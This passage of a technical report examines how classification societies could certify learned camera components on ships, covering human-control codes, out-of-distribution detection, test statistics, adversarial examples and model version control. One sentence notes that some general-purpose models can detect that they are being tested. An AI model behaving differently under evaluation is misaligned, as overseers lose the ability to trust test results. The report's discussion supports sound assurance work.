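| A4 | Full automation | The system acts without approval and informs the operator only in an emergency |
| H1 | Human in the loop | A person initiates the action and monitors it |
| H2 | Human on the loop | The system initiates the action, and a person monitors it and can intervene |
| H3 | Human out of the loop | Nobody monitors the system, but a person can intervene when alerted |
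| H4 | Human behind the loop | Nobody monitors or controls the system, and people intervene only after an incident |

The provider plots the two codes on a grid that marks which combinations are compatible. This should expose contradictions, such as a file that specifies human approval of each decision for a system that acts without waiting for it.

The codes are harder to apply than they look. In one example in NI692, a model predicts maintenance needs, and an operator checks its recommendations and adjusts the schedule. That matches the definitions of A1 and H1, but Bureau Veritas labels it A0 and H4. H4 is also hard to reconcile with the guidelines' recommendation that operators be able to halt or override the system at any time.

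H3 deserves the most scrutiny from a certifier because the person acts only on an alert, and a silent failure produces none. According to *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a paper on hazard detection for autonomous vessels, the IMO's 2024 draft of the MASS Code called for systems to detect whether they were still within their operational design domain, and to notify the crew and the operator when the ship left it. The paper adds that the ship has to remain safe between the alert and the moment a person takes over. Both the notification and the safe handover depend on the system detecting that the ship has left its domain.

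### The data sheet of the bearing sensor

The invented camera of Koch and colleagues, an "image-based bearing sensor", shows how hard that detection can be. Besides the limits on light, ship type and motion, its data sheet specifies a 122° field of view straight ahead and defines "clear visibility" as no precipitation, fog, spray or dust.

Koch and colleagues divide the sensor into two modules so that an auditor can examine each separately. The recognition module draws a box around every ship it finds in the pictures. The bearing module converts each box's position into a direction in degrees, which it displays and sends to other equipment in a standard marine data format. Each module needs its own operational design domain. The recognition module's domain is largely the list of limits on the data sheet, while the bearing module's domain depends on the boxes it receives.

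Dividing the component into modules helps because the modules fail in different ways. Finding the ship depends on what the network has learned. Calculating a bearing from the bounding box is mostly geometry, and a tester can compare the result with radar.

Koch and colleagues want every input to have a fixed range, and a module to give no output when an input is outside its range. The auditor should test that the module does this. This rule is stricter than the degraded state in NI692, and it suits a display that an officer can do without. But a blank screen could mean either that no ship is there or that the sensor has stopped working, so the display has to distinguish the two.

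To apply this rule, the sensor has to detect when the ship is rolling more than 5°, but the data sheet lists only the video feed as an input. Without a motion sensor, it would have to estimate the roll from the horizon in its own pictures. Adding a motion sensor would be an inexpensive fix, and an approval should require one.

The limit to cargo ships is stranger because it restricts which ships other people sail past the camera, not how the owner uses it. To avoid reporting a ferry, the sensor would have to recognise that it is not a cargo ship. The data sheet also does not specify whether detecting the ferry would be an error, since a ferry is a ship but not one of the identifiable types. If the sensor misses a fishing boat, the manufacturer can say that the boat was outside the approval, which is little help to an officer who was relying on the screen.

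### Limits that the camera has to judge for itself

The limits in these examples differ a good deal in how anyone could enforce them:

| Limit | What can check it |
|---|---|
| Temperature from −15 to 55 °C | A thermometer |
| Roll of no more than 5° | A motion sensor |
| Daylight | A light meter, or a clock and the ship's position |
| At least 90% of sensor data | Software that counts what arrives |
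| Visibility above 2 nautical miles | An officer, a visibility meter or a comparison with radar |
| Cargo ships only | Identification signals, from ships that transmit them |

A visibility meter measures the air around the ship, so it can miss a fog bank a mile ahead. An officer can do better by noting how far away ships are on radar when they come into view, but this takes attention that the equipment is supposed to save. The manufacturer will be tempted to estimate visibility from the camera's own pictures. Glare or dirt that hides a ship may then also keep the equipment from detecting that something is wrong.

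Tesla's cars provide evidence on this arrangement. Their driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, relies only on cameras, and Tesla added a function that should detect when the cameras' view has degraded and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine.

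Nine crashes among an estimated 2.4 million cars show that a camera system can fail to detect ordinary limits on its own performance. They don't give a failure rate, and NHTSA thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The investigation is still open. In July 2026 the regulator asked Tesla, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise and how far it can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. A classification society could ask the maker of a ship's camera the same questions before approving it.

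Some pictures meet every written limit but could still lead the component to make a dangerous mistake. A picture with a low sun dead ahead, for example, counts as daylight and has no precipitation, fog, spray or dust. The manufacturer could add a limit on the sun's angle, which a computer can calculate from the time, position and heading. Unusual ships are harder to write limits for, because no manufacturer can list every unusual outline in advance. A heavy-lift vessel carrying an oil rig is a cargo ship, but its outline may resemble nothing in the training pictures.

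### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers call such a picture an out-of-distribution input, meaning one that differs significantly from the training data. The training data and the operational design domain cover different sets of pictures. A picture of the heavy-lift ship on a clear day is inside the domain but unlike the training data, while a picture taken at dusk is outside the domain even if the training data includes thousands like it.

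An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. One common score uses the probabilities that the network assigns to its possible answers. If the largest, max p(y = k | x) over the classes k, is low, the detector treats the picture x as unfamiliar. Another score measures how far the network's features, the numbers that its second-to-last layer computes from the picture, are from the nearest class. This distance is min (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c) over the classes c, where e(x) stands for the features, μ_c for their average in class c, and Σ for how they normally vary together.

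*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither score measures whether an input is out of distribution. A low top probability means that the network can't clearly assign the picture to one of its training classes, which also happens with familiar but ambiguous pictures. A large distance means that the features are atypical, but a network only learns features that help with its own task, so an unfamiliar picture can still have typical features.

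In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. The training hadn't required features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped. The distance method scored 0.537, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Similarly, a network trained to tell cargo ships from sea and sky need not learn what distinguishes a cargo ship from a drilling platform.

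Li and colleagues found similar failures in networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, so the problem isn't limited to networks with only three. They also trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, an advantage that no detector has in service, and it still couldn't separate the harder sets cleanly. Keeping only the most informative features improved the distance method by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the best features for one kind of unfamiliar picture made the method worse at detecting others, so a manufacturer would have to know in advance which kinds to expect. The methods do sometimes achieve reasonable results on benchmarks, and the argument applies to detectors built from a network's own outputs and features, not to comparing the camera with radar.

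A system that finds objects in a scene can also fail by overlooking one. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for this task, counts unknown objects that a system overlooks separately from those it mistakes for a known class. At sea, if the camera labels a drilling platform as a cargo ship, the officer still has a box to look at. If the camera draws no box around the platform, a detector that scores only the boxes cannot flag it.

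Researchers also disagree about what a detector should flag. Some hold that a network should cope with glare, noise and other changes in appearance, and that a detector should flag only new kinds of object. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), which deals with high-risk uses such as medical imaging, argues that the system should also detect changes in appearance that make an input unfit for the task. This position is more useful to a certifier, since glare can hide a ship completely. But the paper acknowledges that there is no universal boundary between changes to tolerate and changes to flag, so each approval would have to set its own boundary.

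The maritime evidence is limited. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) describes a learned model that predicts a vessel's future state and warns if that state is likely to become abnormal. The model beat two alternatives in most scenarios, but its performance varied with the vessel and the amount of noise, which complicates type approval. It has yet to be tested on real operational data from industry. *Foundation models on the bridge* uses a fast anomaly alert for camera images and gives only a few examples of it working at sea.

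Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, nevertheless say that a rigorous safety demonstration needs such detection, with caveats for the engineers who build it in. That is reasonable as long as the certifier treats the detector as another component with its own function, limits and errors. The bearing sensor takes 15 pictures a second, or 54,000 an hour. If a detector wrongly flagged one ordinary picture in 1,000, it would raise 54 false flags an hour, probably in bursts because successive pictures are so alike. The manufacturer could require several flagged pictures in a row before an alarm sounds, or raise the threshold for flagging a picture, but either change would let more unfamiliar ships through without a warning.

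Bureau Veritas's example evaluation requires an accuracy of at least 0.80 on data from outside the training distribution. This measures whether the model still gives the right answer on unfamiliar inputs, so a model could pass without ever raising an alarm. An approval that relies on alarms also needs acceptance criteria for the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector must flag and for the false alarms that the crew can tolerate. Both can be fairly lenient for a display beside an officer who is keeping a lookout. At H3, nobody is watching until the alarm sounds, so the detector must flag a much higher share, and the detectors that researchers have tested so far give a certifier little reason to assume that a manufacturer can achieve that.

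## Testing a sample whose inner workings cannot be read

If a camera cannot reliably flag the pictures it will misjudge, the certifier has to establish its error rate before approval. Type approval usually settles such questions with a few days or weeks of tests, and the approval also covers conditions the laboratory never tried. This is sound engineering for a pump controller, but it depends on a kind of inference from tested to untested conditions that can't be made for a neural network.

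### Why a few tests are enough for a controller

IACS's *UR E10* (2023), the specification for environmental tests, requires the laboratory to run equipment on alternating current at 6% above the rated voltage and at 10% below, each time with the frequency 5% too high and then 5% too low. These four runs are the corners of a rectangle that contains every steady combination of voltage and frequency the equipment should meet. Two more runs add brief disturbances, in which the voltage deviates by 20% for 1.5 seconds and the frequency by 10% for 5 seconds.

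A higher voltage heats the controller's power supply, and a lower one weakens the pull on a relay. Both effects grow steadily, so a controller that works at all four combinations of extreme voltage and frequency should work at everything in between. Nobody needs to test it at, for example, 3% above its rated voltage with the frequency slightly low. Similarly, a controller that has run for 16 hours at 55 °C will almost certainly run at 40 °C.

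Some measurements also show how close equipment is to failing. Under an older edition of IACS's *UR E10* (2014), the laboratory measures insulation resistance before exposing the equipment to damp heat. Moisture lowers this resistance gradually, so a second measurement afterwards can identify a controller that still works but has little margin left.

Engineers also know the limits of this reasoning. A bracket may resonate at 40 Hz but not at 30 or 50, so the laboratory sweeps through the whole range of vibration frequencies. Similarly, passing an electromagnetic test at 2 GHz is no evidence about 6 GHz. When wireless links raised the frequencies in use from 2 GHz to 6 GHz, IACS revised two of its electromagnetic tests, according to the history in its *UR E10* (2024).

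Ordinary software responds less smoothly than hardware to changes in input. A controller may start the standby pump at 2.9 bar but not at 3.0. However, a programmer wrote that threshold, so a reviewer can find it in the code and a tester can try a pressure on either side of it.

### A change too small to see

A neural network also has thresholds, but nobody wrote them or can list them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They started with a photograph that a network identified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. For each number in the picture, they calculated whether raising or lowering it would mislead the network more, then changed it by about the smallest step that an ordinary digital picture can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but the network identified it as a gibbon with 99.3%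 confidence.

The explanation is largely arithmetic. Suppose one unit of the network multiplies each of n input values by a weight wᵢ and adds the products. If every input moves by a tiny amount ε in the direction that increases its product, the sum changes by ε Σ|wᵢ|. No single input changes visibly, but the total change grows in proportion to n. The camera that Koch and colleagues invented takes pictures of 2,592 by 1,944 pixels with three colour values each, so n is about 15 million.

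Random noise is much less dangerous because its effects mostly cancel out, growing only with the square root of n, which is about 3,900 for this camera. Random noise at sea is therefore unlikely to cause an error like classifying a panda as a gibbon, and the experiment doesn't measure how often a camera will fail in service. But it does show that we can't infer from correct results at the corners of the rectangle that results in the middle will be correct, because a correct answer on one picture doesn't guarantee a correct answer on another that looks identical to it.

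### A German proposal for a black-box audit

Koch and colleagues developed module K, an assessment procedure, in 2021 and 2022 and published it in 2024. Under it, the authority would treat the component as a black box, seeing only its inputs and outputs.

The authority first confirms that the product contains AI and that the manufacturer has divided it into modules. It also checks each module's operational design domain and acceptance criteria. It then obtains test data, runs them through the component and compares the results with the criteria. A component that fails any step fails the audit and goes back to the manufacturer for more work. The manufacturer can keep its design secret, and the authority can use the same procedure for every type of model, including types not yet invented.

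A network can do well on the pictures it learned from and badly on others, so the authority has to test it on data that the manufacturer never used. This rules out any public collections the manufacturer trained on. The authority can buy data, generate it, or reuse data from an earlier approval of a similar component.

Before the test, the manufacturer sees sample data from the authority and may adjust its description of what the component can handle. Koch and colleagues intend this to clear up misunderstandings, which is reasonable. But a manufacturer that finds difficult pictures in the sample could also narrow its description to exclude them. The authority should record every such change in the approval's operating limits, so that buyers can see what the manufacturer has excluded.

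A manufacturer may also get a substandard camera approved by submitting enough versions of it. Suppose the authority designs its test so that a camera just below the required standard has a 5% chance of passing. If the manufacturer submits 14 versions of such a camera, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Using new pictures for each attempt doesn't prevent this, so the authority also has to count the failed attempts as evidence.

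Module K appears to have gone no further than the study. The directive still has its original five modules, and Bureau Veritas knew of no international maritime regulations dedicated to AI as of January 2025. The EU instead regulated AI across all industries through its AI Act of 2024, which also amended the directive.

### Four misses in 984

To illustrate the audit, Koch and colleagues give a set of invented results for their camera:

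| | Camera reports a ship | Camera reports no ship |
|---|---|---|
| Ship nearby | 980 | 4 |
| No ship nearby | 1 | 265 |

The camera has to find at least 95% of the ships. It missed 4 out of 984 (0.41%), so it passes easily. It also has to keep false alarms to at most 5%, but this limit has two possible meanings. The data sheet's wording suggests a share of the camera's detections, which gives 1 in 981, or 0.1%. Koch and colleagues describe the audit using a share of the non-ships, which gives 1 in 266, or 0.4%.

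The camera passes on either reading, but the difference between them could be large at sea. If one picture in a hundred contained a ship, a camera that raised a false alarm on 5% of the others would produce about five false detections for each real one and still meet the second version of the criterion.

Four misses in one test don't prove that the true miss rate is 0.41%, because another 984 pictures might produce two misses or seven. Statisticians therefore calculate an upper bound. They look for the miss rate p at which the chance of seeing four misses or fewer would be only 5%:

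Σ C(984, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁹⁸⁴⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summing over k from 0 to 4.

The solution is about 0.93%, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate. A camera with a higher miss rate would do this well less than one time in twenty. The bound is still far below the permitted 5%.

The calculation assumes that the 984 results are independent, like coin tosses. But the camera takes 15 pictures a second. If each result is one frame, and the frames are consecutive, they cover only 66 seconds of video. They could all show the same tanker in the same light, and a network that finds a tanker in one frame will probably find it in the next.

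The tester should score each encounter, meaning one ship coming into view on one occasion, and count it as a miss if the camera doesn't report the ship early enough for the officer to act. Failing to detect the ship in four scattered frames would not count as a miss, but failing to detect it in every frame until it is half a mile away would.

If the 984 frames came from 20 encounters and the camera found the ship in time in all of them, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 14%, so the test would not show that the camera meets its 95% criterion. To show that it does, the authority needs 59 independent encounters with no misses, or 181 with four misses.

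Labelling errors in the test pictures also matter. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined the test sets of ten widely used datasets and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. At that rate, 984 pictures would contain about 32 wrong labels, eight times the number of misses in the example. An authority therefore has to check its labels before it can measure a miss rate below 1%.

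### Thirty million encounters without a miss

A 5% miss rate may be acceptable for a display on the bridge, but a system that steers by what it detects needs a much lower rate, so it must be tested on many more encounters.

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than p, the tester needs this chance to be 5% or less. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, the tester needs about 3/p encounters without a miss. This is known as the rule of three.

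The last column of this table assumes that a ship meets 50 others a day:

| Miss rate to rule out | Encounters needed without a miss | Time for one ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | Just over a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1.6 years |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million | 1,640 years |

A single miss raises the number of encounters required from about 3/p to about 4.7/p, so ruling out a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 encounters. A fleet of a hundred ships could demonstrate a rate of 1 in 10,000 in about six days, if the encounters were independent and covered the range of weather, waters and traffic that the approval covers. For 1 in 10 million, the same fleet would need 16 years, and by then the manufacturer would probably have replaced the network.

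Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate was no higher than American drivers' 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Testing alone can therefore support a modest claim about a learned component, but a claim of very high reliability needs other evidence.

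### Weighting the conditions and simulating the rare ones

Testers can get more from a test by dividing the operational design domain into conditions and estimating how often each occurs. Engineers call these frequencies an operational profile. The overall miss rate is Σ wᵢpᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of encounters in condition i and pᵢ is the miss rate in that condition.

Suppose 90% of encounters happen under a high sun, and the camera misses 0.1% of those ships. Another 9% happen under a low sun, where it misses 1%. The remaining 1% involve a pale hull against a low sun, where it misses 20%. The overall miss rate is 0.09% + 0.09% + 0.20% = 0.38%, close to the result in the example. The rarest condition accounts for more than half of the misses, but a random sample of 984 encounters would contain only about ten cases of it.

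Using the model, the tester can see that a few dozen more encounters with pale hulls against a low sun would be more useful than thousands under a high sun. The tester can also recalculate the overall miss rate when the ship changes its route. If those pale-hull encounters rose from 1% to 10% of the total, replacing some under a high sun, the overall miss rate would rise to about 2.2%.

Someone still has to choose the test conditions. Ten features, such as sun angle or hull colour, with five levels each give almost 10 million combinations. No fleet can test them all, so engineers must combine most of them into groups and assume that the network behaves similarly within each one. The panda experiment gives reason to doubt that assumption. The rule of three also applies within each group.

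Simulation can fill the groups that ships rarely encounter. Koch and colleagues recommend generated data partly because the manufacturer can't have trained on them. An authority can alter real pictures, such as by mirroring them or adding objects, or create new ones with a game engine or an image generator. The study includes scenes of ships in a storm made with DALL-E 2, then a new image generator.

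Koch and colleagues assume that altered real pictures make a better test than purely artificial or purely real ones. They base this on research in which training with altered pictures improved networks more than training with purely artificial ones. That research doesn't settle whether altered pictures make better tests, because a mirrored picture of a tanker may help a network learn but doesn't add a second encounter to the test.

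A simulator can run a million encounters quickly and produce a very precise miss rate for simulated pictures, but the authority still has to know whether that rate applies at sea. If the camera has found all of 300 real ships, those encounters rule out a miss rate above 1%, and accepting any lower figure means trusting the simulator. A simulator is more convincing as a way to find failures. If it produces a glare pattern in which the camera misses ships, testers can check the result against photographs of real ships in similar light.

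### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated range. Bureau Veritas accepts it as one method of validating a system, and lists an international standard on using it to assess the robustness of neural networks.

The classic case is *Reluplex* (2017), in which Katz, Barrett and colleagues examined 45 small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 300 simple units and five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed. They proved, for instance, that within certain ranges of distance and angle the networks never report that the way is clear, which no amount of testing can establish for every possible input.

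The ship camera has 15 million inputs instead of five. Researchers have since verified much larger networks than those in *Reluplex*, but usually they prove only that no change below a given size to one particular picture alters the answer. Such a proof covers the panda picture and all its near-identical copies, but not the changes caused by a slight roll of the ship. A roll of 1° shifts the edges of the camera's picture by about 23 pixels, which changes many values by far more than the proof allows.

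A proof also needs a mathematical statement of what is correct. For the aircraft, engineers can define "close and straight ahead" as ranges of numbers, but nobody can specify which combinations of 15 million numbers show a ship, which is why the manufacturer trained a network. Formal verification is therefore more promising for the bearing module, whose task is mostly geometry, or for a simple safeguard that stops the ship when radar and camera results conflict.

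### Whether it works and how it works

Interpretability research tries to find out what a network's calculations depend on. Koch and colleagues exclude it from their study on principle. They argue that manufacturers need to know how a network reaches its answers, while an authority needs to know only whether the answers are right. They also hold that examining a model's inner workings would be possible only for models built from explicit rules.

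*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes an experiment that is a good argument for checking how a classifier reaches its answers as well as whether they are correct. The researchers deliberately trained a poor classifier on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, most of them correct, to 27 students who had taken courses in machine learning, and ten of the students trusted it. After the researchers highlighted the parts of each picture that had determined the answer, only three did.

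A ship camera could learn to rely on wakes in the same way, and would then find moving ships but miss those at anchor. If the authority's pictures also contained few anchored ships, the camera would pass the black-box audit. But an auditor who saw the wake highlighted would know to add pictures of anchored ships.

However, the tools are not good enough to be the only basis for passing a component. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found that some popular highlighting methods produced similar pictures even after they replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, so those pictures can't show what the network had learned. Newer methods trace the network's calculation but are also incomplete. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that theirs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried on a language model.

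Koch and colleagues are right that an authority can approve a modest claim without understanding the network. If a 95% success rate is enough, 59 independent encounters without a miss support it. But ordinary type approval has always included a review of the design. The classification society reads the drawings and the list of failures before it tests anything, and uses them to decide what to test. Confidentiality is a weak reason to give up this review, because manufacturers already show societies confidential designs.

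An authority should therefore ask for whatever the manufacturer knows about the network's inner workings and use it to choose harder tests. It shouldn't accept a plausible explanation in place of a test result. There is an even stronger case for examining the inner workings of general-purpose models, because some can detect that they are being tested.

### Controlling the training data

Aviation regulators faced the limits of testing long before machine learning existed in aircraft. They want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of flying and more than testing can cover. They therefore also require evidence of how the developers specified, wrote and reviewed the software.

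The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has extended this approach to machine learning under the name "learning assurance". The developer uses the operating conditions to set requirements for the data, then shows that the data cover those conditions. It keeps training and test data separate, records how it trained the model, and checks the model again once it runs on the aircraft's hardware. EASA's 2024 guidance applies to systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

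Reviewing the training records is the closest equivalent to examining a pump controller's drawings. An assessor who finds no anchored ships in the training pictures has identified a probable weakness without understanding the network, and the camera's maker can correct it before the test. The approach would also work well with a black-box audit, since the authority could use the same records to check that its own pictures are new to the network.

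But learning assurance doesn't produce a miss rate. A requirement for more pictures of anchored ships only changes the network's parameters. It can't be traced to particular lines of code, as a requirement given to a programmer can, so someone still has to test whether the network learned the right thing from the pictures.

A large dataset can also have few examples of important conditions. The Bureau Veritas guidelines give the example of a collection of 50,000 labelled images. If one image in 1,000 shows a pale hull against a low sun, the developer has 50 such images. Even if the developer kept all 50 for testing and the network found every ship, the result would show only that the miss rate in those conditions is below 5.8%.

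### A certified man-overboard detector

Lloyd's Register has already certified a system with a learned component on the basis of its performance. The system, Zelim's ZOE, analyses video from a ship's cameras to detect people falling overboard. Zelim announced the certificate in a press release, which The Maritime Executive published as *Zelim's ZOE Becomes First Fully Certified Man-Overboard Detection System* (2026).

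The certificate is based on ISO 21195 (*Ships and marine technology*, 2020), which covers waves of up to 2.5 metres and speeds of up to 25 knots, in conditions without precipitation. Testers use a manikin of a specified size instead of a person. A human operator must review each alert, decide whether somebody has gone overboard, and record the cause of each false alarm.

ISO warns that a detector may perform less well in other conditions, or with people whose size differs from the manikin's, and that nobody can currently quantify the loss. A manufacturer of pump controllers can usually estimate how they will perform a few degrees above the rated temperature, but ISO is right not to promise a similar estimate for detectors.

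The tests have three phases, the last on a working ship. The detector must find at least 95% of simulated falls and average fewer than one false alarm a day, according to *MARSS successfully completes ISO 21195 Phase 3 testing for MOBtronic man-overboard detection*, a competitor's press release in Marine Business News. ZOE ran for 90 days on the cruise ship *Ambition*. Zelim reports that ZOE detected 97% of simulated falls and raised fewer than one false alarm a day.

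The 90 days are good evidence about false alarms, because the cameras were exposed to birds, spray and passengers the whole time, and the period included winter weather. The strength of the evidence for the detection rate depends on the number of simulated falls, which Zelim's announcement doesn't give. If ZOE missed three of 100 falls, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be 7.6%, so the test would not show that it meets the 95% detection requirement. With the same 97% result, it would take roughly 350 falls to show that.

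The competitor, MARSS, published more useful figures for its MOBtronic detector. MOBtronic found the manikin in every one of more than 100 launches, made at different times of day and from different positions on the ship, which puts the upper bound on its miss rate at about 3%. It averaged 0.45 false alarms a day over more than 90 days. MARSS announced this in February 2026, two months before Zelim's release, so the word "first" in Zelim's headline deserves caution. Zelim claims more narrowly to have the first system permanently installed on a cruise ship with a certificate from Lloyd's Register.

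A demanding criterion can also restrict where a product works. MOBtronic needs a drop of at least 18 feet from the deck to the water, because its radar must follow a falling body long enough to tell it from something else. A company manager told Yachting (*MARSS' All-in-One Detection System*) that this limit has more to do with meeting the ISO standard than with blind spots in the sensors.

These trials support Koch and colleagues' view that a certifier can test a learned component without reading its inner workings. They were feasible because testers can stage a fall with a manikin whenever they like, and because a 95% detection rate is useful for an event that the crew might otherwise not notice. But testers can't stage tens of thousands of realistic encounters with other ships for a collision-avoidance system, and a system that missed one ship in twenty would be unacceptable if nobody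 else was looking.

### Who sets the pass mark

ISO's committee chose the criteria for man-overboard detectors, and every manufacturer has to meet the same ones. For most learned components at sea no such standard exists, so the applicant proposes its own. The guidelines from Bureau Veritas, NI692, include an example of an evaluation report:

| Measure | Example criterion | Example result |
|---|---|---|
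| Accuracy | At least 0.90 | 0.905 on test data |
| Overlap between predicted and true boxes | Mean of at least 0.75 | Mean 0.77, lowest 0.69 |
| Accuracy after deliberate small changes to the input | At least 0.85 | Mean 0.88, lowest 0.83 |
| Accuracy outside the training distribution | At least 0.80 | Mean 0.82, lowest 0.76 |

These values are illustrations, but an applicant may well copy them, and they have weaknesses. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, so it depends on the mix of pictures in the test. In the invented test of the ship camera, a device that always reported a ship would have an accuracy of 0.79. If 90% of the pictures contained ships, the same device would score 0.90 and pass.

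The example report also gives no sample size. A score of 0.905 is so close to the criterion of 0.90 that it would take more than 9,000 independent pictures to show with 95% confidence that the true accuracy meets it. In the other three rows, the mean is above the criterion but the lowest score is below it. If the lowest score came from pictures taken at night, the model would pass on its mean score despite falling below the criterion at night.

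The third row uses the method that made a network classify the panda as a gibbon. It is a sensible minimum test, but it makes only one calculated change to each picture. Later attacks that search in many small steps often fool networks that withstand this one, so a pass is weak evidence that the network would resist someone determined to mislead the camera.

Bureau Veritas wants the criteria that apply while the system is running to be justifiable and "as stringent as possible", and reserves the right to reject them. It also lets the deployer specify factors that could justify exceeding those criteria, such as heavily blurred images. Such exceptions need close scrutiny, because the system may still need to detect a ship when the image is blurred.

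A classification society should claim the same power over the criteria for approval. For the ship camera, it could reject "95% of all ships" as too vague and require the manufacturer to show, with 95% confidence, that the camera detects at least 95% of ships in each of five kinds of light, counting each encounter once. The manufacturer would then need at least 295 independent encounters without a miss, 59 in each kind of light, instead of 66 seconds of video.

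## Keeping the approval valid through copying, updates and changing conditions

If a camera finds the ship in all 295 test encounters, that result covers one unit running one software version in the traffic and weather of the test. A type approval extends the result to every unit the factory builds and to years of service. The classification society therefore has to assume that each unit matches the sample, that the design stays fixed, and that somebody will notice when the equipment deteriorates. A learned model is easier to copy than a pump, but its maker will want to retrain it, and a surveyor cannot see it deteriorate.

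### Copying the model and building the camera

Manufactured units of the same design vary. A casting may have a pore, a solder joint may be weak, or the purchasing department may switch to a cheaper relay without telling the designers. Under the directive's production modules, auditors look for such differences by testing finished units or by checking the factory's quality controls.

A model's parameters are stored in a file, which a factory can copy exactly. An auditor can check the copy with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number. The same file always gives the same number, and changing a single parameter gives a completely different one. Nobody has found a way to construct two files that share a number under a modern method such as SHA-256. The society records the hash of the model it tested, and the auditor recomputes it on cameras from the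 production line. This takes seconds, so the maker can check every unit instead of a sample.

IACS already requires some of the necessary measures. A supplier must identify every version of its software uniquely, control who may handle the "master files" from which it makes copies, and protect their integrity. Master files can be binary, so a file of model parameters fits the definition.

The hash has to cover more than the parameters, though. Other software resizes each picture before the network processes it, and a threshold sets the minimum score for a box to appear on the screen. If a technician raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 to reduce false alarms, the parameters and their hash stay the same, but the camera reports fewer ships. Bureau Veritas asks the deployer to list the software and libraries a system needs, with their versions. A society could go further and record one hash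 for the whole package, including the settings.

Even an identical package can give different answers on different processors. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer adds first, because the 1 is lost in rounding, and to 1 if it subtracts first. A neural network adds up millions of products, and processors add them in different orders. The differences are usually tiny, but if the system displays only ships that score above 0.5, a ship that scores 0.501 on one processor and 0.499 on another will appear on only one of the two screens.

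Makers also deliberately round a network's parameters to run it on a cheaper chip. If 256 levels cover the range from −1 to 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.008 apart, and rounding can change each parameter by up to 0.004. Koch and colleagues treat a frozen model's behaviour as reproducible, which is right as long as the processor, the rounding and the libraries stay the same.

The camera itself varies like any other hardware. If the factory mounts a lens 1° off its axis, every bearing is wrong by 1°, an error of 97 metres at 3 nautical miles. A new image sensor may match the old one in resolution and frame rate but record colours differently, and the network was trained on the old colours. Koch and colleagues want any change to the camera hardware to trigger a new audit, which would include replacing a sensor with one that a purchasing department might regard as equivalent.

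An inexpensive production test would catch most of these faults. The maker feeds a fixed set of pictures into each finished unit's processor and compares the boxes with those from the approved sample. It then points the camera at a reference scene to check the lens and sensor. A few hundred pictures are enough because the test only has to show that the unit behaves like the sample, not measure the miss rate again.

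An auditor examines a foundry's process because that process makes every unit, whereas a model's maker trains once and then copies the result. Training normally starts from random parameters and uses the examples in random order, so a second run on the same data can produce a network that misses different ships. The society should therefore approve the model file rather than the training pipeline, meaning the data, code and settings that produced it. The auditor still needs records of the pipeline, because without them nobody can later establish what the maker changed in a new version.

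A model that runs on somebody else's server is the hardest to check. In Bureau Veritas's example of a navigation system, a central server on shore works out the best route and speed, and the computers on board exchange model updates and performance logs with the cloud by satellite. A surveyor on the ship can't compute the hash of a file on shore, and the company hosting the file can replace it between voyages. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that the hosted model GPT-4 identified prime numbers with 84% accuracy in March 2023 and 51% in June, although its name hadn't changed. A society could require the host to keep the approved version running, attach a version number to every answer and accept unannounced test pictures. Requiring a local copy would be simpler for any function whose failure could endanger the ship.

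### What the validity date covers

Type approval certificates are usually valid for five years, but some expire sooner. In June 2026, DNV (2026) issued a two-year certificate for a Kongsberg propulsion control system. Renewal lets a society apply its latest requirements. DNV warns in its certificate for a voyage data recorder that regulations and testing standards may change during the five years the certificate is valid.

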